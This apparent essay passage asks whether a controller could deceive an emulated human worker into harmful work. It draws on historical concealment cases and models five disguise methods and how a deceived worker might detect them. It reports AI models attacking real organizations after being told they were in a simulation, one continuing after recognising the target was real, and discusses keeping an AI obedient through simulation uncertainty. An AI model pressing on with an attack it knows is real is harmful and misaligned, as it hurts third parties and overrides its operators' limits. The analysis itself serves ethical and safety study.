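In 1989, the information most likely to make ordinary soldiers refuse orders came from the people they were sent to clear from Tiananmen Square. Jacobs and Buckley describe how crowds stopped the first convoys on 20 May and surrounded them for days. Residents brought the soldiers food, led them to toilets and argued with them. Chen Guang, a 17-year-old soldier, remembered that when one student went hoarse, another took over. The soldiers wrote their names and addresses in the students' notebooks, and some cried when they left. Their commanders, worried that the men might waver, withdrew them to camps at the edge of the city and indoctrinated them for about ten days. On 3 June the soldiers received orders to retake the square "at any cost".

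Some soldiers may have been told an outright lie. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reports a cable of June 1989 in which the British ambassador, Sir Alan Donald, wrote that the 27th Army had been without news for ten days, thought it was taking part in an exercise, and was pleased that a television crew would film it. If true, this would be the purest case of perceptual control in the episode. Donald's source was passing on the account of an unnamed member of China's State Council, whom BBC's *Tiananmen Square protest death toll 'was 10,000'* describes as the source's friend. Donald also wrote that 10,000 or more people had died, when most estimates run from several hundred to somewhat over a thousand, and that the 27th Army had fired on soldiers from other units, when the internal army documents that Jacobs and Buckley saw show that units did not fight each other. The ten days of isolation fit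 what other soldiers remember, but the cable is the only source for the exercise and the film crew.

Many Russian soldiers captured in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine told a similar story. They said that their officers had called the build-up at the border an exercise, and that they learned of the invasion only hours beforehand or after they had crossed. They were speaking on camera to their captors, so they had reason to claim ignorance, and Western governments had been publicly predicting an invasion for weeks. But so many soldiers from different units gave this account that some of them were probably telling the truth.

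A few Russians refused once they knew. On 25 February a captain and eleven men of a riot police unit from Krasnodar, who had been training in Crimea, declined to go into Ukraine. Their lawyer said they considered the order unlawful. They lost their jobs. Most of the men who had been misled into entering Ukraine kept going, at least at first, because by then they were in a convoy in a hostile country and under fire.

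Telling soldiers they are going on an exercise deceives them only until they arrive, so it can't make them fire into a crowd without knowing the crowd is there. But it does bring them to the scene before they have had time to think, talk to one another or call home, and they learn the truth where leaving is hardest. The same happened to the men trucked to Józefów. Nobody has measured whether this reduces refusal overall, and sometimes it fails. Li Xiaoming, a radar operator in the 116th Division in 1989, told Jacobs and Buckley that his commander learned of the bloodshed on the way to the square, kept the troops in the eastern suburbs and pretended that the radio had broken, though Li could still remember frantic voices asking where the division was.

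### Where everyone knows

In most workplaces that divide up an unpleasant job, no one lies to the workers. The political scientist Timothy Pachirat worked undercover in a Nebraska slaughterhouse for more than five months and described the experience in *Every Twelve Seconds* (2011). The title refers to how often, on average, an animal was killed. Of the roughly 800 people in the plant, only a handful took part in the killing and fewer than twenty could see it. The rest handled carcasses, parts of carcasses or boxes. Workers on the kill floor told Pachirat that only the "knocker", who fires a steel bolt into the animal's skull, really killed anything.

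They all knew that cattle were dying on the other side of the wall. The layout kept them from seeing it and let them think of the killing as someone else's work, much as the trains to Treblinka did for the policemen. But the work is legal, most people in the surrounding society eat the product, and few of the workers could easily find other jobs, so we can't conclude that the walls are what prevents refusal. Someone who sees nothing wrong with killing cattle has no moral objection to act on, whether or not he can watch. Pachirat's later job in quality control let him move freely around the floor, and the supervisors and inspectors who could also see all of it kept coming to work.

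### How often did hiding the facts matter?

| Case | Hidden fact, and from whom | Who found out | Who then refused | Role of concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Himmler's audiences, Eichmann | Nothing important | They all knew | Nobody on record | Idle |
| Policemen at Józefów | The task, from the men, until dawn | All of them | About a dozen at once, 10 to 20% in time | Mostly idle |
| The same men at the deportations | The sight of the killing, but not the fact | They knew already | No count | Helpful as distance |
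| Los Alamos | Rotblat's reason for leaving, from his colleagues | All knew by May 1945 that Germany was beaten | Rotblat | Idle for most, though a lie might have kept Rotblat |
| Xu Qinxian | Little from him; other generals' doubts | Xu knew the order and the weapons | Xu, for a day | Idle with Xu, perhaps helpful with the rest |
| Troops in Beijing | News and, reportedly, the purpose | All, once on the streets | At least one division commander, by evasion | Helpful |
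| Russian soldiers, 2022 | The invasion, by prisoners' accounts | All, at or after the border | Small groups | Helpful in getting them there |
| Slaughterhouse workers | The sight of the killing | They all know | Hard to tell, since people quit for many reasons | Helpful at most |

Concealment wasn't clearly necessary in any of these cases. The men at Józefów knew everything and had permission to leave, and the killing still went ahead. Where concealment helped, it mostly delayed people's finding out, kept doubters apart or spared people an ugly sight. The familiar view of the Holocaust is about right that distance and divided labor made the work easier to bear, but it is wrong if it means that ordinary people took part because they didn't know.

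A controller should not take too much comfort from this. A government that lost Rotblat or the lumber merchant had thousands of other people to do the work, and Trapp could give his dozen objectors other duties. A controller with a single emulated virologist has no replacement if the virologist refuses, and the few people who did refuse sometimes did so because of what they believed about the work.

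The record is also biased in two opposite directions. Defendants and prisoners exaggerate their ignorance, so there was less deception than they claim. But people who are completely deceived never refuse and rarely stand trial, and historians have little reason to look for them. Most of the tens of thousands who worked at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned what they had been making from the news about Hiroshima. Some of them might have quit in 1944 if they had known, but they never knew there was anything to refuse, so they don't appear in lists of famous refusals.

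Nearly everyone in the table also ended up somewhere the truth was hard to miss, such as a forest, a street full of people or the wrong side of a border. Their commanders could control what they heard on the way but not what they saw when they got there. An emulated worker's controller would control both, so the worker could go on believing it was in an exercise until the work was done.

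## How could harm be hidden from an emulated worker, and would the work still get done?

Even if a controller can deceive an emulated worker until the work is done, the work must still be usable, and a worker with false beliefs about a job may do it badly.

A controller can hide the harm in five ways: by leaving out the context, splitting the task among several workers, relabeling the people and things in it, staging a justification, or passing off real events as a simulation. Offices and armies already use cruder versions of all five. Each method removes a different belief that a person must hold before refusing, and some take much more work to maintain than others.

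### Leaving out the context and splitting the task

The easiest method is to not tell the worker what the work is for, so that the worker never believes that the work affects anyone or that the effect is harmful. The controller has no false story to maintain, but he has to keep out other sources of this information, such as news reports and talkative colleagues, and have an answer ready for when the worker asks.

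In Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), reporters from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism describe how Appen, an Australian company that pays people around the world to prepare data for AI systems, gave workers instructions for each task but did not name the client. The reporters saw contracts worth $17 million that US military agencies gave Appen between 2005 and 2020. One worker, a Somali refugee whom the reporters call Ismail, transcribed recordings in a camp in Kenya at various times between 2015 and 2018. The platform hid even the project manager's name. Ismail and his friends often asked each other what the work was about, and never found out. His case shows that people can do careful work for a long time without learning its purpose, but the reporters could not establish whether his recordings went to the military, so we don't know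 whether there was any harm to hide.

Ismail's recordings also came in pieces. One might be two minutes of somebody in a market, and the next a person complaining that the city was becoming less safe. Splitting a task can hide the harm, because no single piece reveals it. It can also hide the worker's contribution, because each piece seems too far removed from the result to matter.

Compartmentalizing work takes more effort than simply not telling workers what it is for. Someone has to divide the work into pieces that make sense separately, reassemble the results and stop the workers from comparing notes. Whoever does this usually knows more than the workers do. A manager of Somali workers at Appen, whom the reporters call Will, knew that some of his projects were for military agencies. He thought of most of them as peaceful, but during one he felt he was "part of a war somewhere" and could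 not get further answers. Compartmentalization leaves the knowledge with fewer people, but any of them might refuse.

Office workers eat lunch together, go home to their families and read newspapers, but an emulation could do these things only if its controller allowed it. Copying would make it even easier to split up a job. Shulman suggests saving an emulation at its most productive moment, starting a copy whenever a short task comes up, and deleting the copy when it finishes. He proposes this to get more work out of the same computers, but it would also mean that no copy handled more than one piece of a job. For example, copies of one engineer could design every part of a weapon, with each copy seeing only one part.

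Longer tasks are harder to split this way. Shulman would let the emulation learn what a job required, save it again, and make the copies from that version. Every copy would then remember the training, and learning enough to design all the parts would probably show the engineer what they are parts of.

### New names for the same things

Relabelling keeps the structure of the task but changes what the worker thinks it involves. If the clerk's dissidents appear as customers with overdue accounts, he may still believe that they are real people but not that he is harming them. If they appear as faulty machine parts, he no longer believes that his work affects anyone.

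Companies that hire people for data work already do a mild version of this. Tech Policy Press reports that projects often carry only a short description or a nickname, such as "Spoofy Doo", with nothing about the client, and that workers often have to sign an agreement not to discuss them. But a nickname doesn't hide the material itself, so someone labelling photographs of tanks can still see what they show.

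An emulation's controller could rename the contents too. He would need a two-way dictionary so that software could turn real events into false ones for the worker and turn the worker's decisions back into real orders. Everything relevant to the job would need an entry, and the entries would have to be consistent. If account 4471 represents a man, for example, the account has to change in one way when he moves house and in another when he dies. A lookup table could handle the events the controller expected. For the rest, he would need a person or very capable software that understood both the real situation and the invented one.

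### A prank at the airport

In a staged justification, the controller tells the worker what to do and gives a false reason for doing it. Depending on the story, this can keep the worker from believing that the order is unjustified, that the victim doesn't consent, or that anything harmful is happening. The controller has to keep up the story and supply people and documents to support it.

At Kuala Lumpur airport on 13 February 2017, people may have carried out a killing without knowing it. Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after an attacker smeared his face with VX, a banned nerve agent. The police arrested two women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam. Both said they had thought they were taking part in a prank for a hidden-camera show.

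Aisyah, who worked as a masseuse, told the South China Morning Post how she was recruited. In January a taxi driver put her in touch with a man who called himself James and claimed to be a Japanese television producer, but was a North Korean agent. At a shopping mall, he paid her 400 ringgit (about $95) to smear baby lotion on the hands of three strangers, apologise and walk away while he filmed. This took 15 minutes and paid as much as 20 massage customers. More pranks followed at malls and airports, two of them in Cambodia. James put the lotion on her hands, and she smeared it on people's faces from behind.

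When she questioned the work, James told her it was for a big company and that such shows were very popular in Japan. On the day of the killing, nearly everything about the job was familiar to her except the contents of the bottle. Another agent told her the target was an arrogant boss at his company who might get angry, so she should leave quickly. This gave her an innocent explanation in advance for the man's distress and for her own running away.

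The courts never decided whether this account was true. According to Euronews' *Trial to proceed for women accused of assassinating Kim Jong Un's brother* (2018), the judge said the prank defense had not persuaded him. He inferred that the women intended to kill Kim because they aimed for his eyes, then hurried to separate washrooms and looked tense until they had cleaned their hands. But he was ruling only on whether the trial should continue. In March 2019 the prosecutors withdrew the murder charge against Aisyah. Voice of America reports that they gave no reason and that the court released her without acquitting her, while Deutsche Welle mentions diplomatic pressure from Indonesia. Huong later pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of causing injury.

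The women's trip to the washrooms fits either version, since the liquid was oily and Aisyah says she was running from an angry stranger. (She also says she froze two steps from Kim when Huong reached him first, although a police investigator identified her as the second figure running from him on the security video.) The rehearsals are better evidence of deception. Radio Free Asia's *Video Shows Kim Murder Suspect Playing Prank in Hanoi, Defense Says* reports that Huong's lawyers described her practising at an airport in Vietnam two weeks beforehand. It seems a lot of trouble to pay willing assassins for weeks of harmless pranks, although they might also want practice and an alibi.

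If the women were telling the truth, the story worked partly because they didn't need to understand the job to do it well. They only had to approach a man, touch his face and leave. They also had to believe the story for only a few minutes after the attack. The agents flew out that morning, and Aisyah went shopping. Two days later, at a police station, she learned what had happened. She laughed and told the officers they were joking.

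Aisyah had her own reasons not to press her doubts. She says she never really believed she would be famous but liked the money. Her case is better evidence of how to deceive someone poor and trusting than of how to deceive an expert who asks questions. Hiding a danger from people also stops them from taking precautions against it, and this nearly killed Aisyah. Her lawyer says the agents gave the women no gloves and did not tell them to wash their hands, and that the women survived because they washed them within 15 minutes.

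The agents had to build trust with strangers in public and could use each woman only once. If Aisyah had been an emulation, a controller could have saved a copy of her at the end of her last rehearsal and used it for one victim after another. Each copy would have trusted him as much as the first and remembered nothing about the police. Shulman imagines training thousands or millions of copies in different ways and building on whichever performed best. A controller could test cover stories in the same way and choose the most effective one before using it.

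### Telling the worker that it isn't real

A controller can show the worker real events and say that they are a simulation. The worker still sees what happens but doesn't believe that it affects anyone. Unlike soldiers who are told they are going on an exercise, an emulation need not discover the truth when the fighting starts. The controller would need to run enough genuine simulations that another one seems unremarkable, and to explain why this one involves hurting people.

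Virtual reality gives some idea of how much people rely on others to tell them whether a scene is real. Madary and Metzinger (2016), in *Real Virtuality*, point out that its makers can determine a user's entire environment, including invented people, whom they call "social hallucinations". They also describe headsets that switch between a live view of a room and an earlier recording of it. The wearer may forget that the recording is an illusion. These devices make unreal things seem real, whereas the controller would make real things seem unreal, and their wearers have chosen to use them. But if wearers can't distinguish a recording from a live view by looking, they also can't tell when a supposed recording is live.

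Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company's AI models broke into the systems of three real organizations. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and they initially took the real systems for part of the exercise. When signs appeared that the systems were real, one model stopped, another recognised that its target was real but continued, and a third concluded that it was still in a simulation.

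### A district without water

How much a disguise hampers the work depends on what the worker has to know. Suppose an emulated planner distributes a city's water among three districts, Hill, Market and Harbour, each of which needs 40 million litres a day. The reservoir can provide 100 million litres a day. Pumping a million litres to Hill takes three megawatt-hours of electricity, to Market two and to Harbour one, and 200 megawatt-hours a day are available. An equal split would give each district five-sixths of what it needs and use up both the water and the power.

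The controller wants to starve Harbour into submission. If Hill and Market receive their full 40 million litres, pumping it takes 120 megawatt-hours for Hill and 80 for Market. No power remains for Harbour, and 20 million litres sit unused in the reservoir.

A decent planner would object to this plan if she knew what it was, so the controller shows her two factories and an ornamental lake, and asks her to fill the lake last. She sends 40 million litres to each factory and none to the lake, the same allocation a ruthless planner who knew everything would have made.

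The disguise did no damage because the names play no part in the calculation. Write *h*, *m* and *b* for the millions of litres that go to Hill, Market and Harbour. The planner has to make *h* + *m* as large as possible, and then *b*, within these limits:

- *h* + *m* + *b* ≤ 100 (water)
- 3*h* + 2*m* + *b* ≤ 200 (electricity)
- *h*, *m* and *b* each between 0 and 40

The controller can call *b* whatever he likes. He can change the units if he changes them everywhere, and he can redraw the map as long as the same pipes connect the same points. In general, a disguise preserves the answer if every real plan corresponds to exactly one displayed plan and the displayed plans rank in the same order as the real ones. The planner's best plan then translates back into the best real plan.

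But an ordinary computer can solve this problem instantly. The controller would want a human mind for whatever the equations don't cover, and some of that is harder to disguise.

The timing of demand is an intermediate case. Households use a lot of water in the morning, less during working hours, and more again in the evening. The planner needs this pattern to decide when to run the pumps, but a factory with the same pattern looks suspiciously like a neighborhood. If the controller evens out the figures, she will run the pumps at the wrong hours and the taps in Hill will fail at breakfast. He might be able to explain the real pattern by inventing a factory with unusual shifts.

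An emulated worker who thinks he is looking after a lake cannot do much about the people of Harbour. By the third day without water, some of them will break into the main that supplies Market. Others will walk to Hill with buckets or gather outside the pumping station. If they hear that the water is coming back on Friday, they may wait quietly until then and riot on Saturday if it is still off. A planner who knew that people lived there could foresee much of this and prepare for it. The emulated worker sees water disappearing at night, assumes that a pipe has cracked, and sends a repair crew into a district full of desperate people.

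The controller could tell her that animals are damaging the pipe, but then she would plan for animals, which don't believe rumors or bear grudges, and suggest wire mesh. She can predict what thirsty people will do because she knows what people are like. Any substitute that behaved like them in every way relevant to the plan would have to resemble frightened people so closely that she would probably pity it.

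He could admit that people live in Harbour but lie to her about their situation. If he said that trucks were bringing them water, she would have little reason to object, but she would wrongly expect them to stay calm. If he said that rebels held the district and that a short siege would prevent a long war, she would know how thirsty the people were and could predict what they would do. But she might refuse to cut off water to children, whatever the rebels had done. A lie about the reason for the siege harms her planning less than a lie about its effects, but it leaves her with more to object to.

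### What can a controller rename for free?

The example suggests that relabelling leaves the quality of the work unchanged only where the task depends on structure and not on meaning. Structure is how the parts of a job relate to each other, including their number, order and connections. Meaning is what those parts are, insofar as the worker has to use that knowledge. A rough test is whether the worker could do the job as well if every name were replaced with a number.

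The table applies this to some jobs a controller might want done, starting with the easiest to disguise. The order is a matter of judgment, since no one has tested it.

| Job | What the controller could disguise | What the worker must still understand |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical calculation | What the numbers measure | How the steps fit together |
| Scheduling trains | The cargo and the places | Loads, times and connections |
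| Writing part of a program | What the whole program does | What goes in and what should come out |
| Labelling images | The client and the purpose | What the objects are |
| Transcribing recordings | The client and the speakers' identities | What the speakers say |
| Allocating water and power | Names, units and the map | When people need them and what people do without them |
| Sorting dissidents from other citizens | The reason for sorting them | Their opinions and who their friends are |
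| Research on a virus | Who wants the results, and why | How the virus really behaves |
| Writing propaganda | Who is paying, and whether it is true | What the readers fear and want |
| Interrogation | The reason for the questions | When a particular person is lying or afraid |
| Commanding troops in a city | Whether the city is real | How soldiers and civilians will react |

Someone who labels images has to recognise a truck as a truck, so disguising the truck as something else would spoil the work, but a controller could still hide what the labels are for. The jobs in which a worker is easiest to deceive are also among the easiest to hand over to ordinary software, so a controller has the least need for a human mind in those jobs.

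### Labelling for the Pentagon

Project Maven is a fairly good test of the table's entry on images. It was a US Defense Department program to develop AI that could sort through drone video, and Google worked on it. Emails obtained by The Intercept (2019) show that in October 2017 Google sent satellite images to CrowdFlower, later called Figure Eight. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for small payments, marked objects in the images so that the AI could learn to tell buildings from trees. An account executive at Figure Eight said the workers did not know they were working for Google or the military.

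The labelling began to produce results within about a month, as Google's engineers wrote better instructions. The rule predicts this, because the workers had to know what a building looks like from above, and the engineers could explain everything else without mentioning drones. Figure Eight offered similar tasks for driverless cars, so marking objects in pictures would not have seemed unusual.

Google's employees found out about the project in 2018. Several quit, many others protested, and Google announced that it would not renew the contract. The executive said he was unaware of any discontent among the crowdworkers after the news broke, but he worked for the crowdwork company. Its workers were scattered across countries such as Venezuela and Indonesia, with few ways to complain and less bargaining power than Google's engineers. The secrecy apparently did little harm to the labelling, but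 we can't tell whether it prevented anyone from refusing.

### The computing group at Los Alamos

Richard Feynman, in *Los Alamos From Below*, gives an example that seems to contradict the rule. He took over a group that used IBM punched-card machines to calculate how much energy different bomb designs would release. The Army had recruited clever high school boys with engineering ability, sent them to Los Alamos and told them nothing. They punched numbers they didn't understand into cards, and the group finished three problems in nine months. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, got permission for Feynman to tell the boys what the calculations were for. The boys became very excited, started working at night without supervision, and invented better methods. The group then finished nine problems in three months.

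Feynman thought that knowing about the bomb made all the difference to the workers, and says that telling them was "all that had to be done". The rule implies that it should have made none, because adding and multiplying numbers on cards is almost purely structural work.

Feynman's own account suggests otherwise. The group's previous leader had become so fascinated by the machines that he had stopped supervising anyone, and Feynman replaced him. The group also began running two or three problems through the machines at once, on cards of different colors, which raises output without making any one problem go faster. The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Feynman calls it nearly tenfold, and his figures give a factor of nine, but he also quotes a colleague who put the group's output at nearly two problems a month, less than six times the old rate. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory,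 the time per calculation fell from three months to less than three weeks, a factor of a little over four.

Some of the improvement probably came from the lecture. It gave the group a motive, since they now knew they were helping to fight a war. They also learned what the numbers meant (for instance, that a higher pressure meant the bomb released more energy), which would help them notice an implausible result.

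A controller could have provided both by lying. He could have said that the calculations were for blasting a harbor out of rock, and that the harbor would save a starving city. The group could still have invented its cleverest method. They noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the neighboring cards at first and then spread a little further in each cycle, so they could correct it by recalculating about 10 cards instead of all 50. This required understanding how the numbers depended on each other, which would have been the same whatever was exploding.

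Feynman's story is evidence that telling workers nothing can make them less productive, but it doesn't show that a good lie would do the same. Secrecy also wasn't needed to make this group cooperate, because they worked harder when they learned that they were building a bomb.

### What the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know

A lie would have been harder at Oak Ridge, where workers purified the uranium. Feynman says the senior people there knew what they were separating but not how the bomb worked, and the people under them did not know what they were doing at all. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution. He asked whether they planned to handle the purified material the same way, and they said yes, with no idea it might explode.

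The Army knew how much purified uranium a bomb required and assumed the plant would never contain that much. But water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons are far more effective at splitting uranium, so a much smaller amount in solution can start a deadly reaction. Feynman inspected the plant and found another danger that Segrè had missed. Workers had stacked boxes of uranium in one room without considering the boxes on the other side of the wall.

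A colonel wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons work. Feynman replied that nobody could obey such rules without understanding them, and after thinking for five minutes, the colonel agreed to let him explain. The staff then formed groups to make their own calculations, and engineers redesigned the plant.

A controller might have told workers storing uranium that it was an ordinary explosive that becomes unstable in large quantities. They would then have kept the boxes apart, but they would not have known why water increased the danger or why cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, reduced it. Because the danger came from uranium's real properties, a false account would be safe only if it predicted the same accidents as the true one. Similarly, an emulated virologist's controller could lie to her about why he wanted the research, but if he lied about the virus,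 her experiments would fail.

### Did Groves's secrecy slow the work?

General Groves imposed compartmentalization on the whole Manhattan Project, and the rule for nearly everyone was "Stick to your knitting!" According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed for their own jobs and could discuss their work only with designated supervisors. Many scientists rebelled. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer insisted on weekly meetings where the senior scientists could exchange ideas, because he thought they could not solve the hard problems otherwise.

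Groves argued in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that this helped the work as well as protecting secrets, because it kept people from getting distracted by other people's problems. In *Groves and the Scientists* (1995), Goldberg stresses that Groves saw the scientists' contribution as only one of many crucial parts of the project. Most of the project's workers built and ran factories.

Groves and the scientists may both have been right about the jobs they knew best. Kenneth Nichols, the officer in charge at Oak Ridge, later recalled a contest between scientists and the young women without scientific training who operated the uranium separation machines. The women produced more. They knew only that they had to keep the needles on their dials within certain limits, while the scientists kept stopping to find out why the needles had moved. This is one officer's story, but watching a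 dial is a purely structural job, and curiosity could easily interfere with it.

Designing the bomb was different, because nobody could say in advance which facts would turn out to be useful. To decide what each person needs to know, an administrator must already have a good idea of how the work will go. That is a reasonable expectation in a factory that is already running, but not in a laboratory working on unsolved problems. A controller would have the same trouble with the virologist. He wants her because he can't do the research himself, so he wouldn't know which facts he could safely leave out.

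### Interrogators and commanders

Interrogation and command are the hardest jobs to disguise, because they consist mostly of responding to other people's reactions. An interrogator has to notice when a prisoner hesitates, and she can't do that if the controller makes the prisoner look like a faulty machine. If the controller instead lies about who the prisoner is, and says that a captured journalist is a bomber, she will ask about bombs and not about the journalist's sources. To get the sources' names, the controller has to tell her to ask for them, and she may guess why.

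Passing off the interrogation as a simulation avoids these problems. She can see the real prisoner, hear his real answers and ask for the names while believing it is a training exercise. In Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* (1985), a boy destroys an alien species while he thinks he is taking a final exam in military command. His teachers deceive him because they think only someone with great sympathy for the enemy could understand it well enough to win, but such a person could never knowingly wipe it out. A controller who wants to use a decent person's understanding, but expects her conscience to stop her, has much the same problem.

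The novel also suggests what might go wrong. The boy sacrifices ships with real crews because he thinks the crews are imaginary, which happens to suit his teachers. But a controller who wanted his soldiers back alive could not rely on a commander who thought they didn't exist. An interrogator might present the opposite problem by stopping, as some of Slater's participants did, even though she believed the victim wasn't real.

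An emulation also has a reason to object that Slater's participants lacked. If the controller tells her that the prisoner is only software, she can reply that she is software too. He would have to persuade her that the prisoner had no mind. Hanson thought that a convincing invented person would need one, but chatbots can now converse fluently, so the controller could claim that the prisoner was a chatbot. She would then have to read the prisoner's fear closely enough to use it, while believing that he felt none. Some people could probably manage this for an hour, as actors and game players do, and a controller who could restart her from a saved copy might not need her for longer.

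## Could an emulated worker find out the truth?

A worker who is deceived for only an hour has little time to examine the story. Over several weeks, an intelligent person would come across facts that don't fit it, and people have worked out closely guarded secrets from very little evidence.

### Share prices and a secret metal

In 1953 the United States was preparing to test a new type of hydrogen bomb with a secret fuel. Armen Alchian, an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, wanted to know what the fuel was, but RAND's physicists wouldn't tell him. *The stock market speaks* (Newhard, 2014) describes how he found out. He looked up which companies produced the likely metals (lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium) in a government yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for the companies' share prices. Shares in the Lithium Corporation of America had climbed,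 while the others had hardly moved. In January 1954 he circulated a memorandum that named lithium, and two days later RAND told him to withdraw it. On 1 March, in the Castle Bravo test, the US detonated a bomb fuelled by lithium.

Alchian remembered the shares rising from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, but Struby (2024), in *Explosive returns*, collected the prices from old newspapers and found a rise of a little over 20%. Alchian may have been thinking partly of the following year, when the shares rose 461% by Newhard's figures. The smaller rise was still statistically unusual for a few weeks in November and December, but less clearly so if the comparison period ends a month earlier. The company was also about to report revenue eight times higher than the year before, so some buyers may have known about its sales but nothing about bombs. *Popular Science* had already speculated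 in 1952 that lithium might be used in the weapon.

Even so, Alchian got the right answer from public information, because he had a short list of possibilities and the secret had affected figures that nobody thought to censor. An emulated worker could draw up a short list too, but the controller would decide which figures she saw. He could leave out the share prices if he realized they mattered. To be safe, he would have to withhold almost all outside news or invent a replacement, and invented news can contradict itself. He also couldn't censor the figures she needs for the job, such as how much water the supposed lake uses.

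### Twelve odd days

Suppose the water planner starts out thinking there is a 1% chance that her job does harm, which is odds of 1 to 99. Every day she notices something odd. The lake uses most water at breakfast time, or a repair crew doesn't come back. None of this proves anything, but suppose each day's oddities are 1.5 times likelier if the job is harmful than if it is innocent. Under Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability on new evidence, she multiplies the odds by 1.5 each day:

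odds after *n* days = (1/99) × 1.5ⁿ

| Days worked | Chance that the job does harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 11 | 47% |
| 12 | 57% |
| 20 | 97% |

The odds pass even on day 12, and a careful person might want to check long before then.

This example favors the planner because every day is odd. Suppose instead that 60% of days are odd in a harmful job and 40% in an innocent one. An odd day still multiplies the odds by 1.5, but a quiet day is now evidence of innocence and multiplies them by two-thirds, which exactly cancels an odd day. To pass even odds, she needs to see twelve more odd days than quiet ones. In a harmful job, that would take 60 working days on average.

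The calculation also treats each oddity as separate evidence. If a single faulty water meter could account for all of them, twelve strange readings are only slightly stronger evidence than one. A controller can exploit this by telling her that the meter is faulty. If she believes him, the next strange reading is equally likely whether the job is harmful or innocent, so her suspicion stops growing. It may even fall, since the meter could explain the earlier readings as well. He can't do this indefinitely, because a new excuse every week would itself be suspicious, and she might ask him to replace the meter.

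Frequent loyalty tests, which Hanson's emulations already expect, would protect the controller better, because a tester might well plant signs of wrongdoing to see what the worker does. Suppose a worker starts out believing there is a 10% chance that her job is a test, a 1% chance that it is harmful and an 89% chance that it is ordinary. If oddities are equally likely in a test and a harmful job, she will still think a test is ten times likelier, however many oddities she notices. She may become certain that the job isn't ordinary, but her estimate of the chance that she is hurting anyone can never rise above one in eleven. The controller could create this doubt without lying, by telling her that he tests his staff often and then doing so.

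Short runs of the kind Shulman proposes prevent oddities from adding up. If the controller starts a fresh copy of the planner every morning, a thousand copies might each notice one oddity, and no copy's suspicion would rise above 1.5%. Erasing her memory would have the same effect. Bostrom (2001) points out in *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* that whoever runs a simulation can also skip back a few seconds and run it again.

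But one day's copy may have to leave notes for the next, because managing a city's water supply takes more than a day. If the notes mention that the lake needed more water at breakfast time again, they also pass on the suspicion. The controller would have to remove such remarks without removing anything the next copy needs.

### Would she notice?

In *Substitutional Reality System*, Suzuki, Wakisaka and Fujii (2012) tested whether people notice when a headset of the kind Madary and Metzinger describe switches from a live view of the room to a recording. They made the switch while the participant's head was moving, and the recording also followed these movements. In the recording, an experimenter asked simple questions, such as whether the headset was comfortable. All 21 participants answered him, and none noticed the switch. One man raised his hand in front of his face and couldn't see it.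 He was confused, but decided he must have put it somewhere out of view.

The researchers then played each participant a recording of himself walking into the room, and everyone realised that it wasn't live. Ten people went on to see another recording, in which the experimenter told them they were now back in the live scene. Seven believed him, and the other three noticed that the sound was different. When the researchers did return to the live scene, the people who had believed the recording were often no longer sure whether it was real.

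The recordings had a flaw that participants could have used to detect them. When people move their heads, nearby objects normally shift against the background, but in the recordings they did not. No one noticed this unprompted, even after learning how the trick worked. In a second experiment, Suzuki and colleagues told ten people what to look for, and those people detected the recordings at a high rate.

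The planner would have some advantages over these participants. They sat still for a short session, agreed not to look down at their own bodies, and had no reason to suspect anything. She would have weeks to notice flaws, and might have learned before her scan which ones to look for. But the controller could first show each scene to copies of her and correct whatever they noticed. The confusion at the end of the experiment should also worry anyone who hopes to rescue her, because someone who has caught one false scene may not believe a true warning.

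### How much of a world does a worker see?

Some writers think that a false world would be very hard to keep up. *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that warns against building superintelligent AI, considers a proposal to keep such an AI obedient by making it unsure whether its surroundings are real, and argues that the AI would see through this. The real world is large and detailed enough to contain an explanation of how the AI came to exist and far more computing power than the AI needs to run. The AI could also make a brilliant trade on the stock market and watch the reaction. People might make a billion intelligent trades in response over the next day, and the AI's operators could not convincingly fake them.

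Little of this would help the planner. She couldn't read a billion trades, and she has an explanation for her own existence, since she remembers agreeing to the scan. She could try a modest version of the market test by asking an old colleague a hard question about pipes. A good, original answer would show that someone, or something, competent had written it, but not that the colleague had or that anything else in the message was true.

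The false world also only has to include what she looks at. In *Can We Prove the World Isn't a Simulation?*, an excerpt in Nautilus from his book *Reality+*, the philosopher David Chalmers describes the trouble with simulating only part of a world. In the film *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulators have built only Southern California. A character who tries to drive to Nevada finds "road closed" signs, and beyond them the mountains turn into thin green lines. Chalmers thinks a good local simulation would have to fill in more of the world as its inhabitants explored it. But a planner in a virtual office never tries to travel beyond it, and if every emulation works in a plain room, hers gives her no reason to be suspicious.

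Computing power is no great obstacle either. Bostrom argues that a simulation needs only enough detail to keep its inhabitants from noticing irregularities. Distant stars can be crude, and the simulator can fill in what a microscope shows when somebody looks through it. He makes an exception for computers inside the simulation, which have to work properly because their users can check the results. He cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain, and concludes that simulating the brains would probably take more computing power than simulating their surroundings. So a controller with enough computing power to run the planner can probably simulate her office too.

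Bostrom's simulators can invent whatever they like, but the planner's false world has to track events in a real city. The controller has to disguise each event in Harbour before the planner asks why the pressure has dropped. He is more likely to make mistakes in doing this than in drawing her simulated furniture.

If the controller made no mistakes, the planner could not discover his deception by looking. Chalmers argues that nobody can prove they are not in a simulation, because the simulators could have produced any evidence they might offer. In the Nautilus interview *The Simulated World According to David Chalmers* (2022), he limits this claim to perfect simulations and says that people might be able to detect a simulation that used approximations. He also thinks people could get very strong evidence that they were in a simulation, for instance if the simulators turned the Sydney Harbour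 Bridge upside down. Similarly, the planner might find strong evidence that the controller is lying, but failing to find any, however long she looked, would not prove that he is honest.

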